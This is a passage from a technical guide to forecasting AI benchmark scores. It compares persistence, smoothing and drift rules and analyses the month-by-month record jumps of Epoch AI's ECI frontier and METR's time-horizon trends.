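| Linear trend | 49.0 | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| Damped trend | 48.3 | 50.0 | 54.6 |

One month ahead, the forecasts from persistence and the three rules with a slope differ by at most 1.6 points, which is less than the series typically changes in a month. Twelve months ahead, they differ by up to 19 points. A poor choice of rule therefore adds much less error at short lead times, but it is also much harder to detect, because a few months of results will seldom distinguish between forecasts this close.

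The comparison below also includes two more elaborate methods. ARIMA is a family of statistical models that predict a series from its past values, changes and forecast errors. Chronos-2 is a neural network already trained on many time series, so it can forecast a new series without being fitted to it.

### When smoothing beats persistence

Smoothing helps when part of each monthly value is noise that disappears the next month. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, sets out the standard model of this case. The published value *y* is a true level *x* plus noise ε, and the true level itself moves a little each month:

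$$y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta_t$$

Everything depends on *q*, the variance of the real monthly movement η divided by the variance of the noise ε. The best weight follows from an argument about uncertainty. Let *p* be the variance of the forecaster's error about the true level just before a new value arrives, measured in units of the noise variance. The new value has an error variance of 1 in the same units, so the best weight on it is

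$$k = \frac{p}{p+1}$$

After the update, the remaining uncertainty about the level equals *k*. A month of real movement then adds *q*, so the next month starts with *p* = *k* + *q*. After enough months *p* settles at a constant value, which must satisfy *p*² − *qp* − *q* = 0. Solving this and substituting *k* = *p* − *q* gives

$$k = \frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}$$

With this weight, the RMSE one month ahead is 1/√(1 + (1 − *k*)²) times that of persistence.

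| Real movement ÷ noise (*q*) | Best weight on newest value | Reduction in RMSE compared with persistence | Correlation between successive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 19% | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 7% | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.4% | −0.08 |

Smoothing can reduce the RMSE by at most 29% in this model, even if the true level doesn't move. When real movement dominates, smoothing with the best weight is nearly the same as persistence.

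The last column of the table can be used to estimate *q*. A lucky score makes one monthly change too high and the next too low, so noise pushes successive changes in opposite directions. Koopman gives the correlation between them as −1/(*q* + 2), which is always between −0.5 and 0. In the six-month example, the changes are +3, −1, +4, −1 and +3, and their correlation is −0.85. This is outside the possible range because five changes are too few to give a reliable estimate. Even with two years of monthly data, the standard error is about 0.2, nearly as large as the difference between the correlations for *q* = 1 and *q* = 10.

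The weight doesn't have to be exact. A weight of 0.5 gives an RMSE 3% above the best possible when *q* is 0.1, 1% above it when *q* is 1, and 11% above it when *q* is 10. A forecaster who believes that the series has little noise should therefore stay close to persistence.

Growth is a more serious problem for smoothing. If a series rises by *d* points a month, plain smoothing with weight α ends up too low by *d*/α, whereas persistence is too low only by *d*. With a weight of 0.5, smoothing is therefore too low by two months of growth. When *q* is 1, this makes it worse than persistence once monthly growth exceeds a third of the standard deviation of the noise. Adding a drift term to the smoothing rule removes this lag but requires estimating the drift.

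Koopman's model also requires new noise every month. That is realistic for a test with new questions each month, but a frontier score repeats the same measurement, including its error, until a new record is set, so averaging the repeated values removes none of the error. Plain smoothing and the historical mean also produce forecasts at or below the current record, and any forecast below it is almost certainly too low. Smoothing is better suited to series such as the average score of a fixed group of models on each month's new questions.

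### A comparison on dated test questions

The largest recent test of these rules on AI evaluation data is by Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They used 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They counted each of the six Qwen3 models twice, with step-by-step thinking on and off, for a total of 19.

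The researchers tested the models on 12 datasets of dated items. In one, a model assigns US patents to technical categories, and each patent is dated by when it was granted. Others contain court decisions, medical abstracts, software vulnerabilities, news and scientific papers, the oldest from 1999 and the newest from 2025. The researchers grouped each model's results by item date to get a series of scores, such as Llama's accuracy on each month's patents. For every month preceded by at least 12 consecutive months of scores, they gave each rule only the earlier scores and recorded how far its forecast was from that month's actual score.

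The study tests fixed models on items of different ages, so its results concern how well a model's performance on last month's material predicts its performance on this month's. They don't cover the frontier score, which rises because companies release better models.

The age of the items does matter. Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister model Luna in the same way. Both models did worse on newer scientific papers when they had to identify the work being cited, but better on questions about more recent news.

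The table shows each rule's MAE in percentage points for forecasts one period ahead. The monthly column covers 10 of the 12 datasets because two had no usable monthly dates. The last column comes from a separate analysis of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that adds new problems continually.

| Rule | One year ahead | One month ahead | LiveCodeBench, one month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
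| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

One month ahead, persistence has a 20% lower error than the historical mean, and smoothing has a 21% lower error than persistence. Chronos-2, a neural network, has the lowest error, but it beats smoothing by only 0.04 points, which hardly justifies the extra effort for a forecaster who can use a spreadsheet.

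At one year, persistence beats smoothing and every other rule except Chronos-2. The amount of noise can explain the reversal. Five of the datasets contain 10,000 items a year, so the standard error of a yearly score is at most 0.5 points, while a month with a twelfth as many items has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. The yearly scores therefore need little smoothing, and the monthly ones need a lot. If one value of *q* applied to all the monthly series, a 21% improvement over persistence would imply a *q* of roughly 0.07, or about 15 times as much noise as real movement. This estimate is rough because it comes from an average over many different series.

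On LiveCodeBench, persistence and the linear trend share first place and smoothing is slightly worse, although the benchmark looks like an even better case for smoothing. Its 1,055 problems are spread over 24 months, or about 44 a month, so the standard error can reach 7.5 points. But its scores also moved a long way over the two years, which is why the historical mean misses by 15 points. Plain smoothing lags behind such changes, and the lag probably cancelled out the benefit of reducing noise.

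The small differences in that column deserve little weight. The analysis covers 28 models but at most 12 target months, and all the models face the same problems in a given month. If the problems in March are unusually hard, all 28 forecasts will be too high. The advantage of persistence over the historical mean is much more reliable. It is 45% in the main analysis, and it stayed between 39% and 49% when Thomas and colleagues left out months or model families, or removed problems that a model might have seen in training.

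They also found that forecasts gradually get worse as the scores they rely on get older. On LiveCodeBench, after they combined related versions of the same model, repeating a month-old score gave an MAE of 8.2 points, while repeating a year-old score gave 18.7. Accuracy declined more slowly on the other datasets. Large misses grew more than typical ones, so using old results mainly raises the risk of a large error.

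A forecasting rule with lower error doesn't always do better at picking which model will lead. At one month, persistence picked the future leader less often than the historical mean did, although its forecasts were closer. Thomas and colleagues explained this by splitting each forecast error into the average error across all 19 models and a remainder specific to one model. An error that all the models share can't change their order. After they removed the shared error, persistence's advantage over the historical mean fell from 20% to 3%, and Chronos-2's fell from 38% to 23%. For predicting which company will top a leaderboard, testing a rule on the gaps between models is therefore more useful than relying on its MAE.

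Over longer periods, the historical mean can be a very poor way to choose the best model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest historical mean for all 11 target years because of its good results on old papers. A thinking version of Qwen3 32B was the best model in ten of those years.

The study's most useful result for forecasting a frontier score is that the best rule depends on the noise in the series and the time between values. The historical mean is too weak a standard of comparison, because a method that beats it may still lose to persistence. The sizes of the errors don't carry over to frontier scores, because the study doesn't cover the dates and strengths of new models. It also did not include the drift rule, the obvious alternative to persistence when a series keeps rising.

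### How errors grow with lead time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of the drift rule should be, and tested the answer on the costs of dozens of technologies. They start from a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is its average change per period, and the shocks *n* are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *K*. Each shock shifts the series permanently. This is the main difference from a fitted linear trend, in which deviations from the line are temporary. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

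The drift forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive between now and the target date, and the forecaster has only an estimate μ̂ of the true drift. The error after *h* periods is

$$y_{t+h} - \hat y_{t+h} = h\,(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{h} n_{t+i}$$

Independent shocks have variances that add up, so *h* of them contribute *hK*². The estimated drift is the average of *m* past changes and has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies this estimate by *h*, and therefore its variance by *h*². The two sources of error are independent, because one concerns past shocks and the other future ones, and the total variance is

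$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The typical error grows with the square root of the lead time at short lead times, where the first term dominates, and in proportion to the lead time at long ones, where the second term dominates. A series of 24 monthly values gives 23 changes, and a series of six gives five. The table gives the parts of the variance in units of *K*².

| Lead time | New shocks | Uncertain slope, 23 changes | Uncertain slope, 5 changes |
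|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 12 | 6.3 | 28.8 |

With two years of data, uncertainty about the true slope adds 4% to the variance of the forecast error at one month, 13% at three months and 52% at twelve. Better estimates of the trend can barely improve a one-month forecast, since nearly all of its error comes from what happens in that month. With half a year of data, uncertainty about the slope more than triples the variance at twelve months.

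The forecaster usually has to estimate *K* as well. Farmer and Lafond show that this increases the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The factor is 1.1 with 23 changes and 2 with five. The errors also follow Student's *t* distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution.

The same reasoning shows when drift is better than persistence. Persistence has no estimation error, but it misses the true drift entirely, which adds *h*²μ² to its expected squared error. The drift rule adds *h*²*K*²/*m* instead. Drift is therefore better on average whenever the true monthly growth exceeds

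$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The lead time cancels out of this comparison, so the same rule is more accurate at every lead time, and only the size of its advantage changes. If growth is half of *K* and the forecaster has 23 past changes, drift has a 9% lower RMSE than persistence at one month and a 38% lower one at twelve. In the six-month example, *K* is about 2.4 points, so the threshold is 1.1 points a month. The estimated drift of 1.6 is higher, but an estimate from five changes could easily exceed the threshold by chance.

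### Correlated shocks and a test on 53 technologies

The formula holds if each shock is independent of the last. In the cost data, though, a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one extra parameter, θ, which carries part of each shock into the next period:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

They kept the same simple drift forecast and recalculated its error. If σ² is the variance of *v*, the error variance becomes σ²*A*\*, where

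$$A^* = -2\theta + \left(1 + \frac{2(m-1)\theta}{m} + \theta^2\right)\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

Setting θ to zero gives the earlier formula. A positive θ makes errors grow faster with lead time, because shocks reinforce each other. Measurement noise makes errors grow more slowly. Koopman's model corresponds to a θ between −1 and 0, since a lucky value is followed by a correction. The next table shows the typical (root mean square) error that the formula gives, in units of *K*, for series with 23 past changes and the same month-to-month volatility.

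| Lead time | Noisy series (θ = −0.38, or *q* = 1) | Independent shocks (θ = 0) | Reinforcing shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

The three columns are equal at one month because *K* measures how much the series changes in a month. By twelve months, the error with reinforcing shocks is more than twice that of the noisy series. Multiplying the observed one-month error by the square root of the lead time can therefore overestimate or underestimate the error at longer lead times.

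The value of 0.63 comes from Farmer and Lafond's historical test. They started with yearly cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of these are chemicals, but they also include transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. At each point in each series, they estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five changes and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

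The volatility of these technologies ranges from 2% a year for American milk to 83% for DNA sequencing. To pool the forecast errors, the researchers divided each one by that technology's estimated volatility at the time. The squared errors then grew with lead time at about the rate the formula predicts, but with independent shocks the predicted values were about half the observed ones. With a θ of 0.63, the predictions matched the errors across the whole range of lead times, and the distribution of the errors was consistent with the predicted one.

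Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit these same errors, which partly explains why the predicted and actual errors are similar in size. When they estimated θ from each series and averaged the results, they got only about 0.25, which still made the predicted errors too small. They suspect that θ differs between technologies, but their series, often only 15 or 20 years long, are too short to measure by how much. Using θ to adjust the forecasts reduced the squared errors by only a few percent, so it is mainly useful for setting the width of the forecast range.

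The test is somewhat easier than real forecasting because it includes only technologies whose costs fell significantly over the full period. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies those would be, and leaving out the others favours a rule that extends past progress. Even so, progress at the longest lead times tended to be slower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically significant at lead times of up to 11 years.

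Using the cause of progress instead of the date doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts for 51 products based on the observation that costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Even with the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, this method performed only about as well as simple extrapolation over time, because cumulative production grew at a fairly steady rate and so contained almost the same information as the date. The amount of computing power used to train AI models could have the same drawback as a predictor for as long as it grows smoothly.

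The formula for the growth of errors should transfer to monthly AI series better than the value of θ does. Many of the cost figures are averages over a year, and averaging a random walk makes its successive changes positively correlated even when the underlying shocks are independent. A series of end-of-month values doesn't have this problem, so zero is a more sensible starting value for θ than 0.63, or a negative value if each month's figure has its own measurement noise. The assumption of normally distributed shocks is harder to defend for a frontier score, which stays level in some months and jumps in others.

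## Flat months and jumps when new models are released

Because a frontier score is a running maximum, it changes only when a new result is higher. If *F* is the frontier at the end of one month and *N* is the best score among the models added during the next, then

$$F_{t+1} = \max(F_t,\; N_{t+1})$$

The frontier rises only when a developer releases a new model, someone tests it, and its score beats the record. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 12 models released in July 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1 on the ECI) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (161.6). Either would have set a record at any time before late April. But Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 in June, so the frontier stayed flat in July.

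A forecaster can separately estimate the chance of a new record in a given month and the average size of the jump if one occurs. Multiplying the two gives the expected change for the month. With a 50% chance of a record and an average jump of 2 points, the expected rise is 1 point a month, although the frontier may never rise by exactly 1 point in any month.

### Two years of the ECI, month by month

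The table lists every month from September 2024 to August 2026 in which the ECI frontier rose. The data come from Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026, with each model placed in the month of its release.

| Month | New record holder | Frontier at month's end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | (start) |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 |
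| April 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

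The 24 month-end values give 23 monthly changes, of which 12 are rises and 11 are zero. The chance of a record in a given month was therefore 52%, and the average rise was 2.15 points. Multiplying the two gives the mean monthly change, 1.12 points. The median change is only 0.29 points because nearly half of the months were flat.

The jumps varied a lot in size. The largest, from o1, accounts for almost a quarter of the two-year rise. The two smallest came from o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, each an enhanced version of the model that already held the record.

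### Why the better rule changes with the lead time

The next table compares the errors of persistence and the drift rule on this series, in ECI points. The drift is Epoch AI's 14 points a year, or 1.17 points for each month ahead.

| | 1 month ahead | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 23 | 22 | 21 |
| Forecasts with no change in the frontier | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Median rise | 0.29 | 2.22 | 3.48 |
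| MAE, persistence | 1.12 | 2.35 | 3.69 |
| MAE, drift | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.50 |
| RMSE, persistence | 1.88 | 3.06 | 4.10 |
| RMSE, drift | 1.51 | 1.96 | 1.80 |

At one month, persistence has the lower MAE and drift has the lower RMSE. The two measures disagree because they reward different forecasts.

The constant addition to a persistence forecast that minimizes mean absolute error (MAE) is the median one-month change, 0.29, which is also the smallest of the 12 jumps. Adding less than this to every forecast reduces the error in the 12 record months and increases it by the same amount in the 11 flat ones, so the MAE falls slightly. Once the addition passes 0.29, the forecast is too high in at least 12 of the 23 months, and any further increase raises the MAE. Adding the median lowers the MAE only from 1.12 to 1.11, so persistence is already close to the best that a constant addition can do.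 The drift rule adds four times the median and is closer to the outcome than persistence in only 10 of the 23 months.

For squared error, the best constant is the mean. The average squared error of any constant addition *c* is the variance of the changes plus the squared distance between *c* and their mean:

$$\text{MSE}(c) = \text{variance} + (\text{mean} - c)^2$$

The variance is 2.29 for both rules. Persistence adds nothing to the latest value, so its second term is 1.12², or 1.26. The drift rule adds 1.17, which is so close to the mean of 1.12 that its second term is almost zero. Adding the two terms and taking the square root gives RMSEs of 1.88 for persistence and 1.51 for the drift rule.

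The conflict disappears at longer lead times. Persistence is exactly right in 11 of the one-month forecasts, 3 of the two-month forecasts and none of the three-month forecasts. Over three months the frontier usually jumps once or twice, which averages out to roughly steady growth, and the median rise of 3.48 points is nearly the same as the 3.5 points that drift adds. Persistence misses all of this growth. Because the frontier never falls within one edition, the persistence MAE equals the average rise, which keeps growing with the lead time.

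A forecaster judged on absolute error one month ahead can reasonably repeat the latest value. The drift rule was better on these data for squared error, or for any lead time of two months or more.

### Checking the result

The comparison favours drift in one respect, because Epoch AI estimated the slope from models released up to June 2026, a span that covers nearly the whole test period. A forecaster in September 2024 would have seen much slower growth, since Epoch AI puts the trend for models without step-by-step reasoning at 6 points a year.

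A fairer version of the drift rule adds the average of the changes seen so far. Starting it after 12 changes leaves 11 one-month forecasts, for October 2025 to August 2026. Its MAE on these is 1.09, against 1.13 for persistence, so drift does slightly better even on absolute error. In the first 12 months, persistence had the lower MAE, at 1.11 against 1.43 for the fixed drift of 14 points a year. The results differ because 7 of the first 12 months were flat, but only 4 of the last 11. Persistence's advantage at one month is therefore fragile. Drift's advantage at three months is much firmer, with an MAE of 1.73 for the fairer rule and 3.79 for persistence, although only nine forecasts are available.

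The three-month windows also overlap. Two years contain just seven separate three-month periods, and the jump from o1 appears in three of the 21 forecasts. In the one-month forecasts, the o1 jump alone accounts for 45% of each rule's total squared error. Leaving that month out lowers every error, but drift still has the lower RMSE and persistence still has the lower MAE.

All of these figures come from one revised edition of the index. In a slightly earlier edition, which Epoch AI used to study how long each model had led, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Fable 5, by 161.3 to 161.0, which would make June 2026 flat. Such a small gap can easily reverse with new data. In early July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more benchmarks that feed into the index.

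Uncertain release dates can be just as much of a problem. The September edition dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, o1 led for 98 days, which implies that the next record came on 25 March. Both dates fall in March, but if the release had come on 1 April, March would have been flat and April would have had a single rise of 4.39 points. The median change would then be zero, and the drift rule's one-month MAE would rise from 1.25 to 1.35.

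### How long a record lasts

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of leader that Epoch AI counts through June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. Requiring a statistically significant difference would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

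The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes from the same chart that jumps have become more frequent but smaller. The monthly series only weakly supports the claim that they are smaller. The five rises up to August 2025 average 2.7 points and the seven later ones average 1.8, but the earlier average is also 1.8 if o1 is excluded.

A median lead of seven weeks is consistent with a new record in about half of all months, but the chance in a given month depends on how long the current leader has led. The September edition contains 16 completed leads after GPT-4's, ranging from 16 to 104 days, plus the lead of Fable 5, which was 83 days old at the end of August. Of these 17 leads, only 3 ended within 30 days, and 9 of the remaining 14 ended within the next 30. These figures suggest that a model that has just set a record has an 18% chance of losing the lead within a month, compared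 with 64% for one that has already led for a month.

If records came at random, the chance of a new one would not depend on how old the current record was. The more even spacing probably reflects the time that companies need between major releases. In the monthly series from September 2024, a record followed 7 of 10 flat months and 5 of 12 record months. Neither sample is large enough to rule out luck, but the direction makes sense, and a forecaster could reasonably move slightly from 52%.

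Even spacing would also help explain why the drift rule's errors grew so slowly. If monthly changes were independent, the RMSE would have grown from 1.51 at one month to about 2.6 at three months, but it reached 1.80. Flat months tended to end with a jump that brought the frontier back towards the line, although fitting the slope afterwards also reduced the errors.

### Adjusting the chance of a record for known launches

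The 52% base rate already reflects the usual pace of releases. All 11 flat months had at least one new model in Epoch AI's table, so news that some company will release a model next month is no reason to raise the estimate. A forecaster needs to know whether the specific model is likely to arrive in time and beat the record.

For each model *i* that might set a record, the forecaster can estimate the chance *r* that the company releases it before the deadline, the chance *s* that a score appears in time if it does, and the chance *b* that the score beats the current record. The chance of at least one record is then

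$$P(\text{record}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - r_i\, s_i\, b_i)$$

Suppose a company has announced a flagship model for next month. The forecaster gives it an 80% chance of coming out on time, a 70% chance of then having a score by the end of the month, and a 60% chance of that score beating the record, so its chance of setting a record that month is 34%. If all other models together have a 25% chance of setting one, the overall chance of a record is 1 − 0.66 × 0.75, or 50%. If the company then announces a delay and the chance of release falls to 10%, the overall chance drops to 28%. The formula treats the models as independent, which is only roughly true, since something like a backlog at the testing institute would delay every model's score at once.

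An announcement and a release can be weeks apart, so a forecaster has to check whether a leaderboard accepts scores for unreleased models. In late October 2026 the blogger Zvi, in *AI #192*, described Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader of a new index from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models, but nobody outside Google could use it yet. Governments can also affect the release date. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had received clearance from the US government to release GPT-5.6. The model came out on 9 July, and a delay of a little over three weeks would have moved it into August. Some releases are spread over several days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for selected organisations on the first day and for paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Near the end of a month, a question about "release"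 should specify which of these dates counts.

Collecting the four benchmark results that the ECI requires takes time. If a forecast depends on the score published on the last day of the month, a model released on the 28th has much less time to get a score than one released on the 3rd. The release date matters far less if the question dates scores by model release and allows a few weeks for results to arrive.

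**Beating the record.** A forecast of whether a new model will set a record can start with the developer's history on the same measure. OpenAI set 9 of the 12 records in the table. Anthropic released five Opus models between November 2025 and July 2026, and none took the lead on the ECI, although Opus 4.6 scored within 0.1 points of the record that stood before its release. According to Epoch AI, all the models at the ECI frontier since 2023 have come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been 8 points behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. That gap is larger than any of the 12 jumps in the series, so an open-weight launch should hardly change the forecast unless specific evidence suggests the model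 is exceptional.

A strong new model may also only tie with the leader, which leaves the frontier where it was. Zvi reported in *AI #195* in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Even a flagship model from the company with the most ECI records can therefore produce a flat month.

Given a chance *p* of a jump, the forecaster can use the 12 past jumps to make a point forecast. The mean rise is *p* times the average past jump of 2.15 points. The median rise is zero if *p* is below 50%. Above that, it is the jump a fraction 1 − 1/(2*p*) of the way through the past jumps, ranked from smallest to largest. If *p* is 70%, that fraction is 29%, so the median rise is the fourth-smallest jump, 1.15 points.

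| Chance of a record | Rise to forecast for squared error (mean) | Rise to forecast for absolute error (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 52% | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 1.94 | 2.01 |

News about launches matters most when it moves the chance of a new record across 50%. Below that point, the latest value is the best forecast for absolute error, but the best forecast rises quickly once the chance passes 50%. These numbers depend on the next jump resembling the 12 earlier ones, which are a small sample. A forecaster might use smaller jumps if the expected model is only an enhanced version of the current leader, but this is not a firm rule, since GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.8 points above GPT-5.2.

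### Filling the months between records

A monthly series needs a value even for months without a new record. Carrying forward repeats the last record until there is a new one. Interpolation fills the missing months along a straight line between consecutive records. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used daily versions of both, along with one dataset containing only the record-setting models and another containing the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main conclusions were the same with all four.

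Interpolation prevents a change in release frequency from looking like a change in the speed of progress. If the underlying technology improves by exactly 1 point a month and a company releases a model at the end of every fourth month, the carried-forward frontier is 0, 1, 2 or 3 points behind the technology, or 1.5 on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the lag disappears. The carried-forward series gains an extra 1.5 points during the switch, which looks like faster progress even though the technology is improving at the same pace. The interpolated series remains a straight line throughout.

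For testing forecasts, though, interpolation is misleading because it uses the future. At the end of January 2025 the best ECI score was o1's 142.7. Interpolating towards Gemini 2.5 Pro gives 143.5 for that date, a number that nobody could have calculated until the later model existed. The effect on a backtest is large, as the one-month MAEs for October 2024 to May 2026 show:

| How the gaps are filled | Persistence | Drift (14 points a year) |
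|---|---|---|
| Carrying the record forward | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Interpolation | 1.23 | 0.65 |

Interpolation removes every flat month and cuts the largest monthly change from 6.0 points to 2.5. The drift rule then seems twice as accurate as it was, and the one-month comparison, which had been close, clearly favors drift.

Carrying the frontier forward is the right method for a series that a forecaster wants to predict, because the published frontier behaves the same way. But it makes the estimated slope depend on where the series ends. From September 2024 to August 2026, the carried-forward frontier grew at 13.5 points a year, while the rate from the first record to the last, o1-mini to Fable 5, was 14.9. The flat summer of 2026 lowers only the first figure.

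Reading next month's frontier straight off a trend line fitted only to record-setting models would usually give a forecast that is too high, even if the estimated growth rate is correct. Epoch AI's line, which rises 14 points a year, describes how good a model is when it takes the lead, and its prediction interval is for the next such model. At the end of a month, the leader is usually a few weeks old, while the line has continued to rise. The month-end frontier was below the line in 20 of the 24 months, and it was 1.1 points below on average across all 24, or about a month of growth.

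## Steady trends: how much history to use and which curve to fit

The slope of a drift forecast depends on how far back the forecaster looks. A long history averages out random variation between releases, but it may include a period when progress was faster or slower. A short history reflects the current pace, but it contains few models, so one unusual release can change the slope a lot.

### Three growth rates from one series

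In January 2026, METR (2026) gave three doubling times for its 50% time horizon. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The interval for the middle figure runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR gave none for the shortest period. With a doubling time of *T* days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) over *d* days:

| Period used | Doubling time | Growth over 30 days | Over 90 days | Over a year |
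|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 11% | 37% | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 17% | 61% | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 26% | 102% | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. Thirty days of growth at the three rates would raise that to 356, 375 or 405 minutes. This spread of 49 minutes is small compared with METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone, which is more than 500 minutes wide. After a year, the same rates give 19, 37 and 93 hours. The choice of fitting period therefore hardly matters for a forecast one month ahead, but it can matter more than anything else in a forecast twelve months ahead.

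Later results give a rough test of the three trends. The next table extends them from Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, to the release dates of later models.

| Later model | Forecast, 196 days | Forecast, 131 days | Forecast, 89 days | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 9 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours | At least 16 hours |
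| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 14 hours | 24 hours | 49 hours | About a work week |

The last value is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of METR's November update, which also gave a new doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. METR used a new set of tasks for that update, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

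Assuming a work week of about 40 hours, the shortest period gave the closest forecast each time. But all three comparisons start from the same model, Opus 4.5, so they are not really independent tests. If METR's estimate for that model was too low, the steepest slope would look best in every row. The February result also could not have distinguished between the three rates, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

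The 89-day figure may also be partly due to the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which frontier models crossed mostly in 2024. On METR's current tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 82 days. Over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a slowdown, and the later Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were above the 113-day trend. Still, a forecaster who wants a single doubling time has some reason to choose one between 89 and 131 days.

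### A rough rule for the length of the window

Suppose the pace of a series changed by Δ per month, *c* months ago, and a forecaster averages the last *m* monthly changes, where *m* is at least *c*. If the changes are independent with standard deviation *K*, the expected squared error of the estimated slope is

$$\frac{K^2}{m} + \Delta^2\left(\frac{m-c}{m}\right)^2$$

A longer window shrinks the first term, which comes from luck, but increases the second, which comes from the months at the old pace.

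For the ECI frontier, *K* is about 1.5 points. Suppose the pace rose six months ago from 6 to 14 points a year, the rates Epoch AI gives for models without and with step-by-step reasoning. A six-month window, which contains only the new pace, has a typical slope error of 0.62 points a month, compared with 0.55 for a 12-month window and 0.59 for a 24-month window. So even after the pace has more than doubled, a window that is half out of date can be slightly more accurate than one that contains only the new pace. The formula somewhat overstates the advantage of long windows because it treats changes in the ECI as independent. Flat months and jumps partly cancel out, so short averages are less noisy than the formula assumes.

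A small backtest on the monthly ECI frontier supports the same conclusion. It repeats the earlier test of the drift rule that uses only past changes (the last row) and adds versions of the rule that average fewer changes.

| Changes averaged | MAE 1 month ahead (11 forecasts) | MAE 3 months ahead (9 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 3 | 1.24 | 2.39 |
| Last 6 | 1.21 | 2.23 |
| Last 12 | 1.06 | 1.81 |
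| All since September 2024 | 1.09 | 1.73 |

The three-month window did worst at both lead times because it extrapolated recent jumps. At the end of April 2026, just after GPT-5.5 Pro set a record, it implied a further rise of 6.6 points over the next three months, but the frontier rose by only 0.8. This test favours long windows because the frontier grew at a fairly steady pace throughout. A year of data looks like a reasonable default for the ECI, but a shorter window might have done better in a backtest that included the speed-up of 2024.

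### Eight curves on four measures

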